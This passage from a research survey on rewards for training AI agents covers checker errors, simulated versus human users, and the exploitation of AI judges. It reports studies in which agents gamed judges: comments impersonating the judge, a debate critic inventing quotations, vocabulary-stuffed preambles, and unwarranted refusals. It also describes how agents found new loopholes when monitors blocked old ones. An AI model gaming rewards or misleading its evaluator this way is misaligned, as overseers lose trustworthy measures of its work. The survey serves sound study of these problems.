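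Errors are more serious if they follow a pattern that the agent can learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. So did a rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the model learned to use another format.

The outcome was worse when the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Almost every attempt then received the same reward, so the reward barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy levelled off. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with the correct checker. A checker's initial rate of false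 acceptance did not predict how much its errors would harm training.

The leniency bias is more like these systematic errors than like random ones. It occurs mostly on unfinished tasks, which correspond to nearly right answers, and it depends partly on what the agent writes about its own work. An agent that earns full reward for an unfinished task has no incentive to finish it, and could also learn to claim success more convincingly.

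Like a reward model, a judge can become less reliable as the agent changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. OSReward's figures come from a fixed collection of attempts, so they can't show how well a judge would perform on attempts by an agent it had helped train.

The best automatic judges of 2026 are probably accurate enough to filter attempts at ordinary tasks, provided that developers can tolerate a training set in which about 14% of examples are failures. Their verdicts are much harder to trust as the only reward for long or difficult tasks. Random checks by people would help, but they take time. Estimating a 14% failure rate to within five percentage points requires a sample of about 185 accepted attempts, which would take about 145 hours to check at 47 minutes each.

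## Whether generated feedback resembles what real users say and do

Feedback can be accurate about the facts of a task and still be unrealistic, meaning unlike what the agent's eventual users would say. A simulated customer might open with her full name, postcode and order number, all of them correct. An agent trained only with such customers never has to work out which order a person means, so it can be unprepared for real customers who leave those details out.

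### Annotators with built-in mistakes

Researchers first dealt with this problem in simulated annotators. The synthetic oracle that Christiano and colleagues used always picked the clip with more true reward, which no person does. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave such an oracle human failings, one at a time. One version chose with some randomness, and another gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. A third skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, and a fourth called similar clips equal. A short-sighted version gave each step of a clip 90% of the weight of the next, so the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carried more than half of the total weight.

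The two learning algorithms tested did fairly well as long as the labels were correct. On a difficult walking task, a teacher that skipped pairs or declared ties was even more useful than the oracle. When labels could be wrong, both algorithms often did poorly, and Christiano and colleagues' correction for careless answers made little difference. A researcher who tested these algorithms only with the oracle would have missed this weakness. Still, the simulated teachers' failings were educated guesses about how people behave, and nobody had measured whether annotators err 10% of the time.

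Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared their simulated annotators with real ones. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with crowdworkers about as often as crowdworkers agreed with each other (65% versus 66%). But GPT-4 was much more consistent, as one of its labels differed from the majority of three others only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a human label. To imitate human variability, the researchers built a pool of 13 annotators from different models and prompts, then flipped 25% of the labels at random.

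The variability changed the results of training. With human labels, optimising harder against the reward model improved the policy up to a point and then made it worse. The pool of 13 reproduced this decline, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not, so a researcher relying on the single prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

However, feedback from the more realistic annotators produced worse models. Human judges compared the answers of several models with those of an older OpenAI model. They preferred the model trained on human labels 55% of the time, the one trained on the single GPT-4 prompt 50% and the one trained on the pool 43%, slightly less than the 44% for the model before any of this training. Realistic noise helps researchers predict how a method will behave with human labels, but a developer who wants a good model has no reason to add it.

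### People in place of the simulated customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people online to play the customer in τ-bench, a role normally played by a language model. The participants read the customer's instructions, talked to the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey. Three different groups covered all 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers then had 31 models play the same customers.

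In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave both in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do in the meantime.

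Zhou and colleagues summarise such differences in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six components. Four concern behaviour: communication style, how the user gives out information, how the user handles clarification, and how the user reacts when things go wrong. Each combines several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. For each measure, the researchers compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

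Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the two values are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of 47.6. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of 6.7.

The fifth component measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the gap between the two success rates at each level, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks at that level. An average gap of 0.12 gives a score of 88. The sixth component compares the simulator's survey answers with people's in a similar way. The human scores below come from comparing the groups of participants with one another.

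| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. About two-fifths of its distance from people comes from communication style, and some of the measures behind that score, such as the share of messages that contain a long dash, probably matter little to an agent. The index also counts words and phrases without checking their context, so it can count a message as a reaction to an error when the agent has made none. The index is better evidence that simulators differ from people than of how much the difference matters.

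The agent's success rate is more informative. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did when they simulated the user. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to behave like users or characters made the tasks harder, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the instructions rather than to realism.

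More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on the index, while Qwen2.5-7B, a far weaker model, scored 69.5. In a small test on 50 tasks, instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, which was closer to how people behaved, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people.

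### What people thought of the agent

After each conversation, the participants rated the agent, and models answered the same survey. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, which matched people's ratings about as well as the average model did. It rated the agent higher than participants did, by 55% of the scale's length for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, whereas judges of web and desktop trajectories tend to accept failed attempts.

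Inflated ratings do not always harm training. If a model added half a point to every rating, GRPO would cancel the addition when it subtracted the group's average. Inflation is harmful when it crowds ratings so close to the top of the scale that they no longer distinguish an agent people like from one they merely tolerate.

The reward from τ-bench's database check bore little relation to participants' judgments. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same for both groups of conversations.

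Database checks and customer satisfaction can both misjudge an agent. Some of the benchmark's checks are faulty, and a strict comparison can reject a solution that would satisfy the customer. But customers can't see the database. The passenger who paid $6 too much for her flight to Seattle would probably have been content, because the agent never mentioned the cheaper connection. Training only on the database check gives an agent no incentive to be pleasant or quick, and training only on satisfaction could reward it for hiding its mistakes.

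### Training against different simulated users

An unrealistic simulated user may distort a test without harming an agent that trains with it. To test this, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with reinforcement learning, varying only the model that played the user (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*).

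All the simulators in the main experiment started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The simplest role-played a user, with a prompt that gave the user's aim and instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. A second took its opening message from a real conversation and role-played the rest. A third also received a random persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. For the fourth, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict what users wrote in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with OpenAI's models.

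Each conversation had up to five user messages. Two judge models scored it from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. One training run used about 100,000 conversations. People in the researchers' later study took 78 seconds to write a typical message. At that rate, they would have needed more than 10,000 hours to write five messages for each conversation.

In that study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. They preferred the assistant trained with the simplest role-player to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. Both results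 are clearly above 50%, but the margins are modest.

The researchers also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, and in conversations with simulators they had not trained with. The last three columns of the table show the judges' average scores out of 100.

| Simulator used in training | Wins over untrained assistant on WildBench | Tested with simplest role-player | Tested with fine-tuned simulator | Tested with second fine-tuned simulator |
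|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Simplest role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real opening | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with real opening and personas | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real conversations | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

In tests with only the role-player, all four trained assistants would seem about equally good, and about 20 points better than the untrained one. Their scores differ by up to ten points when they are tested with the second fine-tuned simulator, which learned from later conversations and which none of the assistants had encountered. Suh and colleagues note that earlier projects usually tested an assistant with the same kind of role-player used to train it, which would have hidden the problem.

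Most of the improvement among the role-players came from the real opening messages. Adding personas brought no clear further gain on WildBench, where the assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of comparisons against the one trained without them.

Using a larger model as the role-player did not significantly improve the resulting assistant. Newer Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that beat the untrained one 60.0% and 63.3% of the time on WildBench, compared with the original 61.3%. Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants, with win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% for simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that a larger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, while fine-tuning a larger model captures more of how people write.

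### Why a predictable partner teaches too little

The user's messages determine which situations a conversational agent faces, and training can improve the agent's behaviour only in situations that occur. Suppose real users give an incomplete answer 30% of the time and a role-player does so 1% of the time. Over five messages, 83% of conversations with real users would contain at least one incomplete answer, compared with 5% of those with the role-player. An agent trained with the role-player would therefore get very little practice at asking again.

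Small differences also accumulate over a conversation. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and one trained with a role-player, turn by turn. When a role-player was the user, the gap between the assistants stayed roughly constant. When the fine-tuned simulator was the user, both did worse in later turns, but the one trained with the role-player declined faster because each unfamiliar message led it further from the conversations it was trained on.

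A simulator can also be too agreeable. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) points out that uncalibrated simulators often agree with the agent's mistakes. The agent then has no chance to learn how to recover when corrected, and it may learn to seek the simulator's approval instead of completing the task.

The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't separate it from other possible explanations, because the fine-tuned simulator differed from the role-players in many ways at once. Its messages were closer to people's in meaning and length, and it was much better at recognising when a user would end the conversation. These measures broadly matched the quality of the resulting assistants, but others, such as average word length and capitalisation, did not. An index that weights every visible difference equally may therefore be a poor way to choose a simulator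 for training.

The results are compatible with AlpacaFarm, where the more human-like annotators trained a worse model, because the two studies changed different parts of training. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues added human-like noise to the judgments that served as reward, which made it harder to learn what people prefer. Suh and colleagues kept the judges the same and made the user's messages more human-like, which gave the assistant more kinds of conversation to learn from. Developers can combine varied, realistic users with consistent judgments of how well the agent served them.

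The human data also helped without a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write single replies at various points in recorded WildChat conversations. On WildBench, it beat the assistants trained with role-players and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench gives this method an advantage because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. In full conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did better by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from the record of what people wrote. DIAL also depended on human data, but its data came from annotators describing robot demonstrations, while WildChat's came from people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

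### How far these results reach

The people in both studies were role-playing. A participant in the τ-bench study who failed to get a refund lost no money, and one who wanted to finish quickly had a reason to be terse. All lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. The researchers also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants had role-played badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had approved, so the sample may leave out some genuine but untidy behaviour. Real customers could be more patient than these participants or much less patient, and the 63.6% success rate is only an estimate of how the agent would do with them.

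Suh and colleagues reduced this problem by letting participants choose their own topic and answer questions about it before writing. WildBench also consists of requests from people who wanted the answers, and it ranked the assistants in the same order.

The trained assistants were small by current standards. The researchers repeated the WildBench tests with an assistant of 1.5 billion parameters and got nearly the same pattern, but they did not try a larger one. A large model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so a predictable partner may have more trouble narrowing its behaviour. But a large model may also be better at exploiting the partner's habits.

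In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter user simulator on human conversations, including some in which users had explained why they wrote each message. They also taught it 13 awkward habits, such as changing requirements partway through or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with it in eight environments did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulators. But all nine were models, so the advantage may not carry over to real users.

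Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds on 82–84% of τ-bench tasks when leading models play the customer and 63.6% when people do. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with people using the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues took their figure from that study, part of the gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent rather than to simulated customers being easier.

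Training with simulated users can also produce real gains. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a project that used them to train agents in tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. A mid-sized open model trained this way surpassed proprietary ones, and tests with people confirmed the improvement. This result is a reason not to generalize from the 50.6% in Suh and colleagues' study, but it does not show whether more realistic users would have helped UserRL's agents even more.

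Realism also matters more for some tasks than others. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met more of the criteria than the one trained with the simplest role-player, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. In mathematics and coding, the difference was not statistically significant. Suh and colleagues think success in those subjects depends mainly on solving the problem, which is usually stated in full from the start.

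The user still matters when a task has a checkable answer. Every τ-bench task has a specified final state, yet the agent's success rate depended heavily on who played the customer. The agent had to get the facts from that customer before it could change the right booking. The same would apply when a programmer gives an agent a vague request and adds the requirements one at a time, which a benchmark of fully specified coding problems does not test.

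Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. If the agents' ranking changes, the simulated result was misleading. They add that agreement among several simulators does not replace this check. Most general-purpose models tend to make the tasks easier, so simulators may agree because they share that bias.

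## Whether agents exploit AI judges

Training an agent on a judge's verdicts changes the attempts the judge has to assess. If the judge overrates one kind of attempt, the next batch will contain more of that kind, and the judge will be wrong more often.

### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose an agent writes four summaries of the same report and a judge scores each from 0 to 10. Each summary's advantage is its score minus the group's average, as in the simplest version of GRPO.

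| Summary | True quality | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but plainly written | 8 | 6 | +1 |
| Leaves out one finding | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Mostly wrong, but opens by promising full coverage | 3 | 8 | +3 |
| Mostly wrong and badly organised | 3 | 1 | −4 |

The judge's errors average to zero, since the average score and average quality are both 5. Yet training pushes the agent three times as hard towards the third summary as towards the first. The agent can also repeat the third summary's opening promise in every answer, whereas writing complete summaries takes skill.

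Errors that the agent cannot reproduce do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both follow a bell curve and the noise averages zero, an attempt that scores s points above average is really better by

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When true quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, an attempt that scores four points above average is expected to be only two points better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but true quality still rises with it. In the experiments, true quality eventually fell as the score rose, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

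Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's errors an agent exploits first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Some judges accepted a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each such pattern, the researchers calculated its exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per training step:

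exposure = responses per step × share containing the pattern × share of those accepted

Each step used 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 61% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns only about 1.2, so the agent should learn the first pattern sooner. The agent exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

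All of this exploitation occurred on hard problems. On a problem that the agent can rarely solve, an attempt that tricks the judge may be the only one that earns a reward, and training then reinforces it strongly. In the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, if the judge accepts only one attempt in a group of eight, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 each if it accepts six.

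The original model produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them by fine-tuning it. In three runs without planted patterns, the model did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. A flaw in a judge is therefore harmless until the agent happens to produce something that triggers it, and longer training makes that more likely.

### How far an agent can safely optimise

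Gao and colleagues gave the standard account of how true quality rises and then falls. Repeatedly collecting human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's outputs.

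They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and used its square root, d, as the distance. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in gold score was

R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning it was

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the gold score at first, and β reflects how much the small model's errors reduce that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain falls back to zero when d reaches 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

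Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was almost useless. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at nearly the same distance from the starting policy as one with 1.2 billion. Penalizing movement away from the starting policy, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

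Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

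σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among responses and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Extra data raises the limit slowly. If every response is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted the predicted pattern closely.

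The same rise and fall occurs with judges that apply rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

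Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single criterion counted toward the reward every time. Late in training, the stronger judge gave answers to the science questions an average score of 57.4% when training left out half the criteria, compared with 50.4% when it used the full rubric. But the score still fell 16 points from its peak, so the method weakened the exploitation without stopping it.

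A better judge also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by an agent's training judge that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge.

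Even the stronger judge could enforce only the criteria in the rubric. Panels that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges that graded without a rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that how deeply agents exploited an AI judge depended mainly on the judge's own accuracy. When the judge was at least as large as the agent, there was little evidence that exploitation depended on how much more capable the agent was than the judge. However, the study tested only 12 combinations of agent and judge, so it couldn't clearly separate the two explanations.

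### Training against an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to simulate a future in which an older model supervises the training of a more capable successor. The agent was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The agent began slightly below that level and quickly passed it.

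The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and had known answers. The researchers hid these answers from both models and used them only to measure the effects of training. In the baseline, the agent wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour, so six votes out of eight earned 0.75.

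The baseline's reward kept rising, while its accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The researchers also tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of 0. Suppose an agent gives 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is then 0.63. If the agent learns to present its work so persuasively that the judge accepts all 70 correct answers and 25 of the wrong ones, it earns more reward without solving any more problems. The acceptance rate rises from 75% to 95%, but the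 MCC falls to 0.35.

The baseline agent learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The agent also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

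To counter this, Kenton and colleagues added an opponent. An agent called Alice writes a solution, and a critic called Bob argues against it. The judge reads both before voting. If Alice's reward is r, Bob's is 1 − r, so Bob can gain only if Alice loses. For example, six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and him 0.25. The same model plays both roles with different prompts, so getting better at solving problems can also make it better at finding mistakes. Each player can reason privately, and the judge reads only what they choose to present.

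With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. For comparison, the researchers trained another agent on the known answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
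| Known answers | 77.3% |

The peak was 72.6 for the baseline, 74.7 with debate and 77.3 with known answers. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and known answers, or about 45%. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and a single run with known answers.

The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because stopping training late does little harm if accuracy stays near its peak. A developer with known answers can test the model throughout training and keep the best version, but could also use those answers as the reward and would not need a judge. When nobody knows the answers, as with a research proposal or a long piece of advice, the judge's score does not show when performance has peaked. The baseline's reward was still rising while its accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would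 have kept training.

Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice and the researchers used a lower learning rate to keep training stable. When they weakened the judge by disabling its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, agents exploited it sooner. Letting Alice answer Bob's critique then nearly restored the accuracy the standard judge had reached without a rebuttal.

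Simpler changes did not help. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions made the agent exploit it faster, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly. Debates with a critic that did not learn did no better than the baseline.

Another experiment suggests why exploitation spreads so easily. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the agent trained on known answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was much smaller for agents trained to convince the judge. The researchers think this is because a judge tends to make the same mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A few exploitable tasks in a large training set could therefore affect an agent's behaviour on many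 others.

### When the critic misleads the judge

Bob is rewarded for defeating Alice, which he can do without telling the truth. In early experiments without a length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they believe that without such restrictions, agents trained through debate will exploit the judge by default.

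The limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake, and it didn't make him honest. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode this instruction, and by the end he rarely conceded. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem.

In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt. They keep only Alice's first answer when people use the model, so they accept dishonesty from Bob if it makes Alice's answers more reliable. But Alice and Bob are the same model, so that model gets a lot of practice at misleading a judge. The study measured accuracy on mathematics and did not test whether this practice affects the model's honesty elsewhere.

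Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, and their critic misled the judge more successfully. The critic attacked solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were correct. In a longer version of the debate, it agreed with the solution and then condemned it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the accuracy of the solutions kept rising.

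These two results are compatible. If a judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average. The learning signal is weaker, but it still favours correct solutions as long as the critic discredits them less often than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues think the studies differ partly because of how hard their problems were. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so they restricted the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind team used harder problems and did not restrict reasoning length. But it also used different models and put a limit on critiques, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

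Researchers also haven't settled whether the critic needs to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic didn't help. Gould and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, imitated training by selecting the best of many outputs and found that optimising the critic added little.

Mathematics suits debate because a critic can point to a faulty step and a judge can check it. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible rhetoric on subjective questions. Even in mathematics, when they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The same model could learn to recognise correct solutions in a separate test, so persuading the judge was harder for it than recognising the right answer.

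### A judge's vocabulary and its blind spots

An optimiser can exploit a judge without changing any model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes commercial systems in which one language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanation for flagging a problem with a reference explanation. The optimiser instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying problems.

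Nobody gave the optimiser information about the judge's preference for these terms. It found them because copying vocabulary raised the score more easily than improving the analysis did. Wahi's evidence comes from single runs on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, a person who saw only the scores could not have distinguished this change from a real improvement.

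Wahi tried to improve a judge of code quality by revising its instructions, but four rounds of changes never raised its exact agreement with reference scores above the original 46.3%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%, perhaps because it could no longer pick a score first and then justify it. Most of the reference scores came from a model calibrated on human scores, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

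An agent can also pick up a judge's errors without deceiving the judge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. The training set of 750 questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that the model Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, on questions it had never practised, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it named 94% of them correctly, so it hadn't forgotten them.

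To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. With a more lenient grader, the refusal rate was 5% when all twelve counted as correct and 90% when none did. The problem didn't show in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate, because the model refused fewer questions of other kinds. Replacing the judge with a strict majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers. With the vote, the two models in the study refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

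### Judges that gather evidence

Judges such as ProRe inspect the software after the agent has finished, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account of its work. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that the decisive evidence about a computer task may lie in files, settings or background processes that never appear in a screenshot.

A judge with access to the software also needs to know what to look for. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must add notes to every slide of a presentation. As the judge, GPT-5.4 asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. A judge trained to choose its checks looked for a single slide without notes, which was enough to prove that the agent had failed.

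The trained judge decides what to inspect, and a second model carries out the inspection. During training, verdicts reached without an inspection received a larger reward if correct and a larger penalty if wrong. This taught the judge to inspect only when the existing evidence was insufficient.

The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the official checking programs on 74.1% of attempts, averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with worked examples. Most of the difference came from mobile tasks. On desktop tasks the two were almost equal, at 82.0% and 81.4%. When the trained judge supplied the reward for another agent, the agent's chance of completing a task within four attempts rose by 3.2 percentage points, and by 5.4 points on new tasks that involved several applications.

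These gains show that checking the environment can produce a better reward, but not that the reward would stay reliable under prolonged training. The judge was still wrong about one attempt in four, and an agent could learn which parts of its work the judge tends not to inspect. Active checking is also of little use for qualities such as tact or clarity, because nothing the judge could find in the software would settle the question.

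### Judges that change with the agent

Another approach is to update the judge during training, much as Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons of their agents' newer behaviour. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that developers must also measure the judge's reliability on the current policy's answers.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that looks for new tricks during training. A language model reads the agent's recent answers, especially those that training is about to reinforce, and describes any suspicious patterns. A judge then checks later answers for these patterns, and each match lowers the reward. The list of patterns grows in the background, without interrupting training.

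Such a list can cover only the tricks that the monitoring model recognises. Lyu and colleagues blocked one of the planted patterns in each of four runs, and in every run the agent exploited a different pattern instead. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an agent and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle into a form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

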